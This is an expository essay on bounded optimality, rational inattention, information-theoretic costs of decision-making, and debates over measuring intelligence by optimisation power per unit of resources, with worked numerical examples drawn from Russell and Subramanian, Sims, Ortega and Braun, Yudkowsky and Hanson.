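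They therefore proposed choosing among programs instead of among deliberations. The designer chooses a program once, and the agent runs it. The program may do some metareasoning if the improvement in its results outweighs the time lost. The designer doesn't need to account for thinking time separately, because the program is judged by what the agent does and when. The agent avoids the regress because it never has to choose its own program, but the designer still has a hard problem to solve.

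### The definition of bounded optimality

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its task environment. Russell and Subramanian write this as:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

- M is the machine. At each time step it takes in what the agent perceives, runs the program for a limited number of instructions, updates the agent's memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing yet.
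- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
- **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, **E**) is the value of the program. To find it, run l on M in each environment, score everything that happens with a utility function U, and average the scores, weighted by the probabilities.
- l_opt is a program with the highest value.

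The utility function is the designer's measure of success, and the program need not contain it. An insect-like robot that follows fixed reflexes can be bounded-optimal without representing a goal.

Perfect rationality uses the same measure of value but allows any conceivable way of responding to what the agent perceives, whereas bounded optimality allows only behaviour that some program can produce on M in time. Some program always meets the bounded standard, because L_M is finite and one of its members must score at least as well as the rest. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. Its memory could hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one has the best expected results, but nobody knows which.

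### Three rules and an unknown deadline

They turned to a much simpler agent to find such a program. It has a set of decision rules. Each rule has a run time t and a quality q, which is the expected value of acting on it. A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. At the deadline, the agent acts on the highest-quality rule it has finished running.

Their example has three rules. Rule r₁ has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. With a known deadline, the agent should run the best rule that fits, which is r₃ for 8 seconds and r₂ for 6. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, it should run the rule with the highest q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its time in seconds. At c = 0.05, this value is 0.1 for r₁, 0.25 for r₂ and 0.35 for r₃, so the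 agent should run r₃.

The choice is less obvious when the deadline is equally likely to come at any time within 10 seconds. Take the program that runs r₁, r₂ and r₃ in order. It finishes r₁ at 2 seconds and r₂ at 7, and would finish r₃ at 14, which is too late. The deadline falls in the first 2 seconds with probability 0.2, and the agent then gets nothing. It falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, when the agent has only r₁, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, when it has r₂ as well. The value is:

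0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Dropping r₃ from the list makes no difference. Running r₂ alone also gives 0.25, since it meets the deadline half the time. Running r₃ alone gives 0.21 and r₁ alone 0.16, and no other order beats 0.25. The most accurate rule is a poor choice on this machine because it usually misses the deadline.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that uses neural networks to read the postcode on each letter and then sends the letter to a bin. Slower networks were more accurate. A network that ran for t seconds was right with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. Letters arrived at random intervals. If no network had finished when the next letter arrived, the current letter went to a reject bin.

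The simulation had 40 networks to choose from, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and compared four kinds of program:

- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose run time equalled the average interval between letters
- the network that would finish in time for 90% of letters

The sequence and the best single network both achieved the most per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better, with no extra computing power, because it had an answer ready early. A quick network read each letter first, and a slower one improved on the answer if there was time, so fewer letters went to the reject bin. The 90% rule did badly when letters came fast, and the average-interval rule did much worse than the best network when they came slowly.

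Another test varied how regular the arrivals were while keeping the average interval at 20 seconds. This hardly affected the sequence, and the sequence's lead over the best single network grew as the arrivals became less predictable.

Finding the best sequence was a manageable computation. Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal sequence runs its networks in order of increasing quality, so with 40 networks there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, sequences to consider. Their algorithm builds the best long sequences from the best short ones and needs on the order of a million steps. This works because the programs are simple lists and the designer knows each network's accuracy and the pattern of arrivals.

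### People as machines with limits

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people, with the brain as the machine. For a single decision, the best mental strategy is:

h* = arg max ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] ), over all h in H_B

H_B is the set of strategies that brain B can carry out, h is one of them, and E is the expected value. The first term is the value of the resulting decision. The second is the cost of reaching that decision, which depends on how long the strategy takes (t_h), the mental resources it uses (ρ) and what those resources are worth in other uses (λ).

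The regress seems to return here, since people cannot solve this formula each time they make a choice. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to, because they already have good strategies for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and learning. They can use a simple rule without working it out on the spot. Psychologists who adopt the approach assume a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derive the best strategy and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions.

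In one common experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are moving left or right. They earn points for correct answers and choose when to answer. Waiting longer makes each answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little.

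In other experiments, people choose repeatedly between two buttons that give rewards at random. If pressing one is rewarded 70% of the time and pressing the other 30%, the best policy is always to press the first. People tend to press the first about 70% of the time and the second about 30%, which earns a reward on only 58% of presses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Edward Vul and colleagues explained this in 2014 by asking how many times a person should imagine the outcome before each choice.

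For example, suppose each imagined outcome favours the first button 70% of the time, and the person goes with the majority. Imagining an outcome takes one second, and pressing a button and waiting for the result takes ten. Guessing earns 3.0 rewards a minute, imagining once earns 3.16, and imagining three times earns 2.83. Imagining once is therefore best, and it produces exactly the behaviour that looks irrational. Someone who could imagine ten times as fast would do best to imagine seven times, but would earn 3.64 rewards a minute, only 15% more.

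The explanation depends on which strategies we assume the brain has. A person who remembered which button was better would earn 4.2 rewards a minute without imagining anything. A researcher with enough freedom to choose the strategies and the resources each one uses could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for generating testable models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

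Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) tested one such prediction in *Beyond Suboptimality*. Some theories hold that the brain represents what it sees as a full probability distribution over possible interpretations, but people often perform worse than this would allow. Lee and colleagues suspected that participants used shortcuts because they were good enough for the task, so in three experiments on a perceptual decision task they made the shortcuts progressively less effective. The models that best fitted participants' choices had simple representations when shortcuts worked and complex ones when they did not. A poor result on an easy task can therefore understate what an agent can do.

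Even a good program makes mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* cites experiments that compare such puzzles with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. People take longer over the tempting versions and are less confident, so they seem to notice the risk of error. But if a check takes ten seconds and catches an error one time in twenty, it is worth making only when avoiding the error is worth more than 200 seconds. The paper concludes that the wrong answer is irrational but may result from a perfectly rational policy about when to check.

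In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) treats all such verdicts as conditional: a way of proceeding is the best an agent can do given its limits and what counts as things going well for it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for agents that choose how much mental effort to use. It notes that AI alignment researchers have taken up resource rationality because the people AI systems serve have limited minds too. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws on the same work in its account of how language models reason.

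The value of further thinking is also relevant to when people and AI models give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that people sometimes fail quickly because they judge that more work has little value, and that models differ from people in how long they treat further search as promising. To find out whether the models' persistence pays off, the paper proposes randomly assigning them different limits on reasoning length and comparing the results on the same problems.

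### Unknown tasks and programs nobody can find

Das considers bounded optimality the right goal but raises two difficulties. One is that the best program depends on which tasks the agent will meet and how often, and the designer may be wrong about both. Das imagines an agent called Mary who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets one point for each correct one. Even if the designer knows exactly how much computing Mary can use, no single learning method is clearly best across different subjects.

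Russell and Subramanian gave a partial answer. If the agent learns its rules from experience, the value of the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q, with high probability, where ε is the largest shortfall in the quality of a learned rule and ε_q is the largest error in the agent's estimate of a rule's quality. Both shrink with more examples. But the theorem assumes that the deadlines follow a known pattern and that future tasks resemble past ones, and neither is guaranteed in a changing world.

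The other difficulty Das raises is that designing the best program for any reasonably complex task is intractable, and proving that a program is the best may be just as hard. Moving this work from the agent to the designer is still an improvement, because the designer does it once, while the agent would have to do it at every decision. Das suggests the more modest standard of using the best known program and testing it on problems as realistic as possible. This is probably the highest standard anyone can apply outside simple cases like the mail sorter. Under it, an agent that seems to make excellent use of its resources may look wasteful once somebody finds a better program.

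A general-purpose agent complicates the comparison further. Das points out that if it has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets with the same limited memory, its best overall program may not be the best for any one of those tasks. A test on a single task would then make it look inefficient.

### A perfect score on a small machine

Bounded optimality compares an agent only with other programs on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian call it a machine-dependent standard, though they also defined a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality, that allows a program a machine faster by some constant factor. Their three rules show how little the strict standard implies about two agents on different machines. With the deadline still equally likely at any time within 10 seconds, faster machines give these values:

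| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast | Twenty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ alone | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.198 |
| r₂ alone | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.488 |
| r₃ alone | 0.210 | 0.455 | 0.676 |
| r₁, then r₂, then r₃ | 0.250 | 0.435 | 0.674 |

Suppose agent B runs r₂ on the original machine and gets a value of 0.25. No program on that machine does better, so B is bounded-optimal. Agent A's machine is twenty times as fast, but its code is inefficient and uses ten times as many steps as necessary for every rule. A's rules therefore finish in half the time B's take. If A runs r₃, it gets 0.455, which is a third less than the 0.676 that good code would get on its machine but nearly twice what B gets.

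A program can also be inefficient without wasting steps. If A ran only r₁, it would get less than 0.2 at any speed, because finishing sooner doesn't change the advice r₁ gives. B would then win with a twentieth of A's computing power.

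## Putting a price on information

Bounded optimality depends on how many steps a machine can run in the time available. Other researchers ignore the steps and measure how much information an agent can process. The measure comes from communication theory, and they apply it to shoppers, companies and robots.

### Bits and relative entropy

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the possibilities, so it takes 3 bits to single out one of eight equally likely options and 10 bits for one of 1,024. An agent that gave the true answer a probability of q needs log₂(1/q) bits to find it.

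The same unit can measure how far thinking changes what an agent does. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x without thinking, from habit or experience. This is the agent's prior, which here covers choices as well as beliefs. Let p(x) be the probability that it chooses x after thinking. The relative entropy of p from q is:

D(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose someone is equally likely to take either of two roads before thinking. If thinking leads them to take the better road 90% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.53 bits. If it leads them to take the better road every time, the relative entropy is 1 bit. If they already took the better road 90% of the time from habit and continue to do so, the relative entropy is zero.

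### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims brought this measure into economics to explain why people's spending and the prices they set adjust slowly to news, even when the relevant facts are freely available. Economists had explained this by assuming costs and delays, but Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, objected that these explanations had to be elaborate to match the data and were hard to connect to observation. He pointed out that most people come across far more useful information than they respond to.

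Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, therefore treated a person as a communication channel with a finite capacity, like an internet connection that carries only so many bits per second. The person can choose what to attend to, but their actions can depend on the world only through that channel. In 2003 Sims set a fixed cap on the bits. Later models usually charge a price for them instead, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain in a review. The agent then maximises:

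E[U(y, x)] − λ · I(y; x)

Here x is the state of the world, y is the agent's action, U is utility and λ is the price of information. I(y; x) is the mutual information, which is how much seeing the agent's action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state, on average. If the agent takes the same action in every state, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a manager sets a price, and losses grow with the square of the pricing error. If the manager's costs follow a bell curve, each bit of attention halves the typical error in estimating them. With one bit, the price moves on average by 75% of the ideal adjustment, and with two bits by 94%. If information is expensive enough compared with the losses from mispricing, the manager ignores changes in costs altogether. Attention is more useful where conditions vary more, which may be why companies respond more strongly to changes in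 their own markets than to changes in the whole economy.

### The free-energy rule

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a similar rule for a single decision. The agent chooses p to maximise:

Σₓ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy from the prior, in natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The number β sets the trade-off between the two, with each nat offsetting 1/β units of utility.

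To find the best p, consider moving a little probability from one option to another. At the maximum no such move helps, so every option must have the same marginal value:

U(x) − (1/β) · ( ln( p(x) / q(x) ) + 1 ) = constant

Rearranging shows that ln( p(x) / q(x) ) equals βU(x) plus a constant, which gives:

p(x) = q(x) · e^(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is unique because relative entropy is convex in p, as *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* notes.

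Ortega and Braun call β the resource parameter, and it measures the agent's capacity. At β = 0 the agent acts on its prior, and as β grows without limit it always picks the best option. Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0 and the prior gives them equal probability. The agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. If the prior gives the better option only a 10% chance, the figures are 23% and 94%, so more capacity can make up for a poor prior.

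The rule's name comes from physics, where a system at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy in the same mathematical sense. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) stresses that the likeness is formal, with no literal temperature involved. The paper also connects the rule to rational inattention. For a single decision, the agent's penalty is based on the relative entropy from its prior. Averaged over many different situations, this relative entropy becomes the mutual information, and the best prior is the agent's own average behaviour. The price λ then equals 1/β.

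Ortega and Braun also avoid the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding. Their agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its own limits, and an outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and information. The rule is therefore a description of how a limited agent behaves rather than a procedure the agent could follow.

### One key in 1,024 drawers

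Suppose a key is in one of 1,024 drawers. A newcomer has no idea which, so their prior gives each drawer a probability of 1/1,024. An experienced person knows three drawers where people usually leave the key and gives each of them 1/4. They spread the remaining quarter over the other 1,021 drawers, at about 1/4,096 each.

The newcomer needs 10 bits to be certain of choosing the right drawer. The old hand needs 2 bits if the key is in one of the usual places. If somebody has moved it, the old hand needs 12 bits, 2 more than the newcomer.

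With only 3 bits, the newcomer can succeed about 40% of the time. Putting a probability of 0.397 on the right drawer and spreading the rest evenly gives a relative entropy of:

0.397 × log₂(0.397 × 1,024) + 0.603 × log₂(0.603 × 1,024/1,023) ≈ 3.44 − 0.44 = 3 bits

A 40% success rate is possible because the 3 bits are an average over many searches. Halving the drawers three times in every search would leave 128 each time, and a chance of success below 1%. A newcomer who instead used 10 bits in three searches out of ten, and guessed in the others, would succeed 30% of the time. Reaching 40% requires an ideal code that handles many searches together, so 40% is an upper limit.

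| Prior probability of the right drawer | Bits needed for certainty | Average number of random draws to find the key | Best success rate with 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (old hand, usual place) | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 1/1,024 (newcomer) | 10 | 1,024 | 40% |
| 1/4,096 (old hand, key moved) | 12 | 4,096 | 33% |

The third column uses the search model in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015). The agent draws options at random according to its prior, without keeping track of earlier draws, until it hits the right one. If the prior gives that option a probability of q, this takes 1/q draws on average, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that average. The old hand's knowledge saves 8 bits when the key is in a usual place, making the search 256 times shorter, but it makes the search four times longer when the key has moved.

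A good prior therefore replaces search wherever it fits, and it can save information even if it is wrong quite often. If the key is somewhere unusual a quarter of the time, the old hand needs 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5 bits on average, less than half of the newcomer's 10. The newcomer needs fewer bits on average only if the key is somewhere unusual more than 80% of the time.

But an average of 4.5 bits does not help an old hand who can never process more than 3 in one search, and who will usually fail when the key has moved. An old hand with a capacity of 12 bits always finds it. On most days 10 of those bits go unused, but they protect against a change that the prior did not allow for.

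The change does even more harm under a fixed price for information than under a fixed cap. Suppose finding the key is worth 1 and each bit costs about 0.11, the price at which the newcomer would choose to use 3 bits. When the key is in a usual place, the old hand finds it more than 99% of the time. Once the key has moved, the old hand finds it only 14% of the time and uses just 1.1 bits, because a long search is no longer worth the cost.

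Wrong priors can also direct attention to the wrong things, so Maćkowiak and colleagues say they do more damage than in models where information simply arrives. In one of their examples, an employer decides whether to look into an applicant's quality. If the employer's expectations of the applicant's group are low enough, the best policy at the given price of information is to reject the applicant without looking. The employer then learns nothing that could correct a mistaken expectation.

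### Tests on people

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the free-energy rule on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged around a centre. The participant had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched at least one of them in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. The puzzles were satisfiability problems presented as pictures, so participants had to compute the answer rather than read it off the screen.

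Each participant did 90 training puzzles of 10 seconds each, then 285 test puzzles that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know in advance how long each test puzzle would last. Ortega and Stocker estimated each person's prior from their overall choices, and fitted a utility for every answer to every puzzle and a value of β for every time limit.

The less time people had, the more they fell back on the answers they chose most often overall. The rule's predictions differed from the observed choice probabilities by an average of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a version without the prior. β rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the time allowed. The close fit is not very surprising, because the model had many adjustable quantities and its prior came from the same choices it helped to explain. The steady rise of β and the shift towards habitual answers under time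 pressure are better evidence for the rule.

Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, changed the prior directly. Ten people moved a handle quickly to one of four overlapping targets. When all targets were equally likely, their movements carried 1.42 bits about the target under a tight limit on reaction time and 1.56 bits under a looser one. When participants knew that one target would come up much more often, these figures fell to 1.01 and 1.09 bits, with no significant change in how often they hit the target. Part of this drop would have occurred even if people had moved exactly as before, because there is less to find out when one target is likely. But participants also moved more precisely towards the frequent target, which suggests that they used what they knew about the target frequencies.

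### Do bits measure the work of thinking?

The main objection to this approach is that bits do not measure computing time. To an agent that considers all ten digits equally likely, any digit of π carries 3.3 bits, but computing the trillionth digit takes vastly longer than computing the tenth. Sims gave a similar warning about investigation. A clinical trial and a step outside to check for rain can each settle a question with two equally likely answers, so each yields one bit, but he thought it unhelpful to treat them as using the same capacity.

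In the drawer example, a newcomer who opens drawers one at a time must open about 406 to have a 40% chance of finding the key. The relative entropy of that result is only 3 bits, which would suggest eight draws. The number of bits matches the logarithm of the number of draws only when the agent searches until it is certain. Even then, each extra bit doubles the number of draws, so a constant price per bit is wrong if every draw takes the same effort. Ortega and Braun left for future work the question of how this price relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

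One reply is to restrict the theory to cases where it fits. Maćkowiak and colleagues recommend it for repeated decisions with plenty of information available in any form the agent likes. It works less well when people must extract the information themselves. For example, it is much harder to tell whether a screen of balls has 49 red ones or 51 than whether it has 10 or 90, though the answer is one bit in both cases if the two possibilities are equally likely.

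Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran experiments with such balls and found that people paid more attention when more money was at stake. In one experiment, the behavior of 81% of participants was consistent with information having some cost. But participants typically responded less to higher stakes than a price per bit predicts. The predictions were more accurate in a version with letters, where no two possibilities looked especially alike. People therefore seem to ration attention sensibly, but the price of a bit depends on the task.

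Schach and colleagues defend bits as an abstract measure that rises with any resource an agent uses sensibly, because agents use resources to tell options apart better. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea, using the relative entropy of a learned policy in each situation to predict how long a person will take to react. This is reasonable within one task, but it does not give a common scale for different tasks. In Schach and colleagues' experiment, an extra second of reaction time corresponded to about 3 bits when the targets were equally likely and 2.1 bits when they were not.

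In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) link information to time more directly. They consider tasks in which the agent can check its answers, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. An agent that tries every possible program, giving more time to shorter ones, will eventually solve any such task. It takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialised program, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10³⁰.

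Experience helps by making useful programs shorter to describe, because the agent can reuse parts it already knows. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that past data share with the solution. This information is the amount by which having the data shortens a description of the solution. Ten shared bits can make the search about a thousand times faster. The result supports the idea that prior knowledge replaces computing, but it describes the most that the best possible learner could gain, and it applies only to tasks where the agent can check its answers. The same theory implies that an agent with unlimited time needs no experience, since it can solve every checkable task by brute force.

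In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a different measure of information, arguing that the standard one assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The game program AlphaZero, for instance, learned superhuman play from only the rules and a simple learning procedure. By the standard measure it gained almost no information, because everything it learned already followed from those two things. Finzi and colleagues instead divide data into what an observer with limited computing time can learn, which they call epiplexity, and what remains random to that observer.

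On this view, the amount of information in a task depends on how much computation the agent can do. Suppose a program expands a secret 20-bit number into a string of 1,000 seemingly random bits. An agent that can test all 1,048,576 possible numbers can identify the right one from the beginning of the string and predict the rest. An agent that can test only a thousand will almost always fail, and if the program is good, the rest of the string will look like coin tosses to it. The larger agent needs 20 bits to know the whole string, while the smaller one needs nearly 1,000.

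## Results per unit of resource, or results in total

Agent A gets 100 units of result from 1,000 units of computing, and agent B gets 50 from 50. Which is better depends on whether we compare total results or results per unit of computing. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring results in bits and dividing by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division made little sense. Some other researchers have defined intelligence without reference to resources, and others have divided by data or energy instead of computing.

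### Optimisation power

The measure that Yudkowsky set out in *Optimization* (2008) requires a list of the possible outcomes and the agent's own ranking of them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one. Then:

optimisation power = log₂( number of possible outcomes / number at least as good )

Suppose someone looking for a flat in a town with 64 to let ends up in the one they rank fourth. Four of the 64, including that one, are at least as good, so a random pick would do as well one time in 16, and the result scores 4 bits. The best flat would score 6 bits. Picking at random scores 1.4 bits on average, so a low score is little evidence of skill. An agent with 20 bits of power can achieve a result that a random pick would match about one time in a million.

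Yudkowsky used rankings because utilities have no fixed scale. As he explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five, or adding three to each, leaves its preferences unchanged. Average utility therefore can't be used to compare agents that want different things.

The number of bits depends on what is on the list. If the town also had 64 ruins to let, the same flat would be worth 5 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a more extreme example, a program that must output 10 million binary digits, either all ones or all zeros. Only two strings qualify, so a correct answer is worth 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce it. A pleasant song of the same length is worth fewer bits, because there are many pleasant songs, but it is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because people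 see the short program at once. Someone trying random strings would find it harder than the song. Bits measure how small the target is, which may have little to do with how hard it is to hit for an agent that knows a good method.

When Yudkowsky restated the definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Hanson commented that it was not yet clear how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals.

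### Natural selection as a wasteful optimiser

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose rating AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory input. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as spent, not as produced. A commenter on the post noted that if resources don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility.

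His main example of a powerful but inefficient optimiser was natural selection. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he used two standard formulas to show how slow it is. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearers 1 + s times as many children as other members of a population of size N. Then:

chance that it spreads to everyone = 2s

generations this takes, if it happens = 2 ln(N) / s

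A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, which takes 768 generations in a population of 100,000. In a population of a million, a particular mutation may appear only once in a hundred generations. On average it would have to appear about 17 times before it began to spread, which would take about 1,700 generations, and spreading would take another 921.

Adaptations with several parts take even longer. Suppose one gene gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have a second gene. When only 1% of the population has the second gene, the first gene's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. The second gene usually has to spread before the first one does. A human programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

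Natural selection nevertheless produced every living thing, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that engineers could not yet build a self-copying system the size of a butterfly. He argued that human engineers would make far better products if they had natural selection's resources, which he put at 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Picking the best of 10⁴⁴ random tries would give about 147 bits on average. Natural selection achieved far more because it keeps changes that work and builds on them, so it is wasteful only in comparison with people. One commenter replied that imitating it could still be worthwhile for someone with a computer fast enough that each trial would take little time.

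Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also used this division in a 2012 paper, on which Muehlhauser had invited comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. They imagined two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, although one needs much more computing time and other resources. The two have the same optimisation power, but the one that uses fewer resources seems to optimise more intelligently. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used.

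### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, would give those two agents the same score. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

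An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second gets 0.1 from the pair. An agent with a perfect score in the second and nothing in the first gets about 0.001. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore ranks very low. A simple program that records which actions have earned reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment.

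The formula places no limit on the agent's internal workings. Legg and Hutter considered definitions that mention limited resources and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, they affect every agent's results anyway. If they are not, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, and argued that people would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They agreed that finding efficient algorithms is a key goal of AI, but kept efficiency out of the definition.

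The rat is a good argument that everyday talk of intelligence concerns what an agent can do. The claim that resource limits are superfluous is weaker, because Legg and Hutter's own formula leaves them out. In their model the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent takes to act. A chess program that took 10⁵⁰ times too long to move would score no worse for it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a measure that accounts for these limits. Their agent is part of the environment. The environment computes the agent and can modify it, so the environment's limits on time and memory apply to the agent too. They describe the result as merging Legg's measure with bounded optimality.

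### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky's bits could measure output. His complaint was about the division. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe the output from each combination of inputs:

output = f(computing, memory, data, …)

Each method has its own function f for a given task. The partial derivative of f with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes as that input increases and the others stay the same.

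A single ratio of results to resources can mislead even about one agent. An agent that draws outcomes at random from a very large set and keeps the best achieves about 11 bits on average with 1,024 draws, and about 21 with about a million. Its bits per draw fall more than 500-fold although it runs the same program, and judged by this ratio it is most intelligent when it draws only once.

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method" and gave an example. Two minds work in the same domain with the same goals. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed.

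An 80-bit target is about a trillionth the size of a 40-bit one. If the first mind searches at random, doubling its operations would take it only from 40 bits to 41, so the second mind must have a far better method. But if the task consists of separate 40-bit problems, the first mind could spend another trillion operations on a second problem and reach 80 bits too. The two figures do not show which of these is true. As one commenter pointed out, nobody knows what either mind would achieve with the other's resources, and some minds may be unable to use more.

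Yudkowsky did not think production functions solved the problem. He pointed out that a partial derivative is also a division, of extra output by extra input. But a production function gives that ratio at every level of resources, so it can show where more computing stops helping.

His other objections were stronger. Economists usually add up different inputs and outputs at market prices, but ideas and designs are hard to price, and a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. Prices also come from people or firms working out what things are worth, which is part of the intelligence he wanted to measure. An observer can't easily infer values from an agent's behaviour either. An agent that would give up two processors for one unit of memory may be right about what memory is worth, or just bad at using processors. Hanson accepted that a production function might leave out relevant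 details, but still thought it "far closer to reality" than the ratio.

Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs then have no ranking. For example, among Russell and Subramanian's decision rules for an unknown deadline, r₂ did better than r₃ on the original machine but worse on one twice as fast, so neither is better at every speed. Agents A and B cannot be ranked from their original figures either, because those figures do not include B's result with 1,000 units or A's with 50. If both rates stayed constant, B would get 1,000 and A would get 5, so B would rank higher.

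Yudkowsky later put a related question in economic terms himself, asking what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself.

### What counts as a resource

Readers of Muehlhauser's draft found other problems with the ratio. One pointed out that if the ratio counted all resources, an AI could not become more intelligent just by adding hardware, which is arguably its strongest advantage over people. The ratio might also rate bacteria as smarter than humans, since bacteria achieve far less but use far fewer resources. Bacteria can also do well on total results for some goals. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

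The same reader suggested separating internal resources from external ones. Humans are more capable than dogs because they have larger brains, but having more money doesn't make a person cleverer. In Legg and Hutter's model, internal resources affect only which action the agent chooses, whereas external resources affect which actions are available to it. The reader proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power with the available actions held constant, which would give no credit for solving a puzzle by bribing the examiner.

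Another reader replied that the line between internal and external resources is hard to draw. Hands seem external to the brain, but a person who lost them would find it harder to make notes or write programs, and so to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands. The proposal is clearer for agents A and B. If computing is an internal resource, A's 1,000 units are part of A, and the comparison is again between totals.

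A third commenter suggested testing total power directly by putting two agents with incompatible goals in the same world and seeing whose goal is reliably achieved. On this view, total power "determines who ends up ruling the world", and intelligence turns resources into power. But another commenter noted that A might beat B, B might beat C and C might beat A. No single score for each agent could then predict every winner. The test also leaves out tasks without an opponent.

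### Dividing by experience

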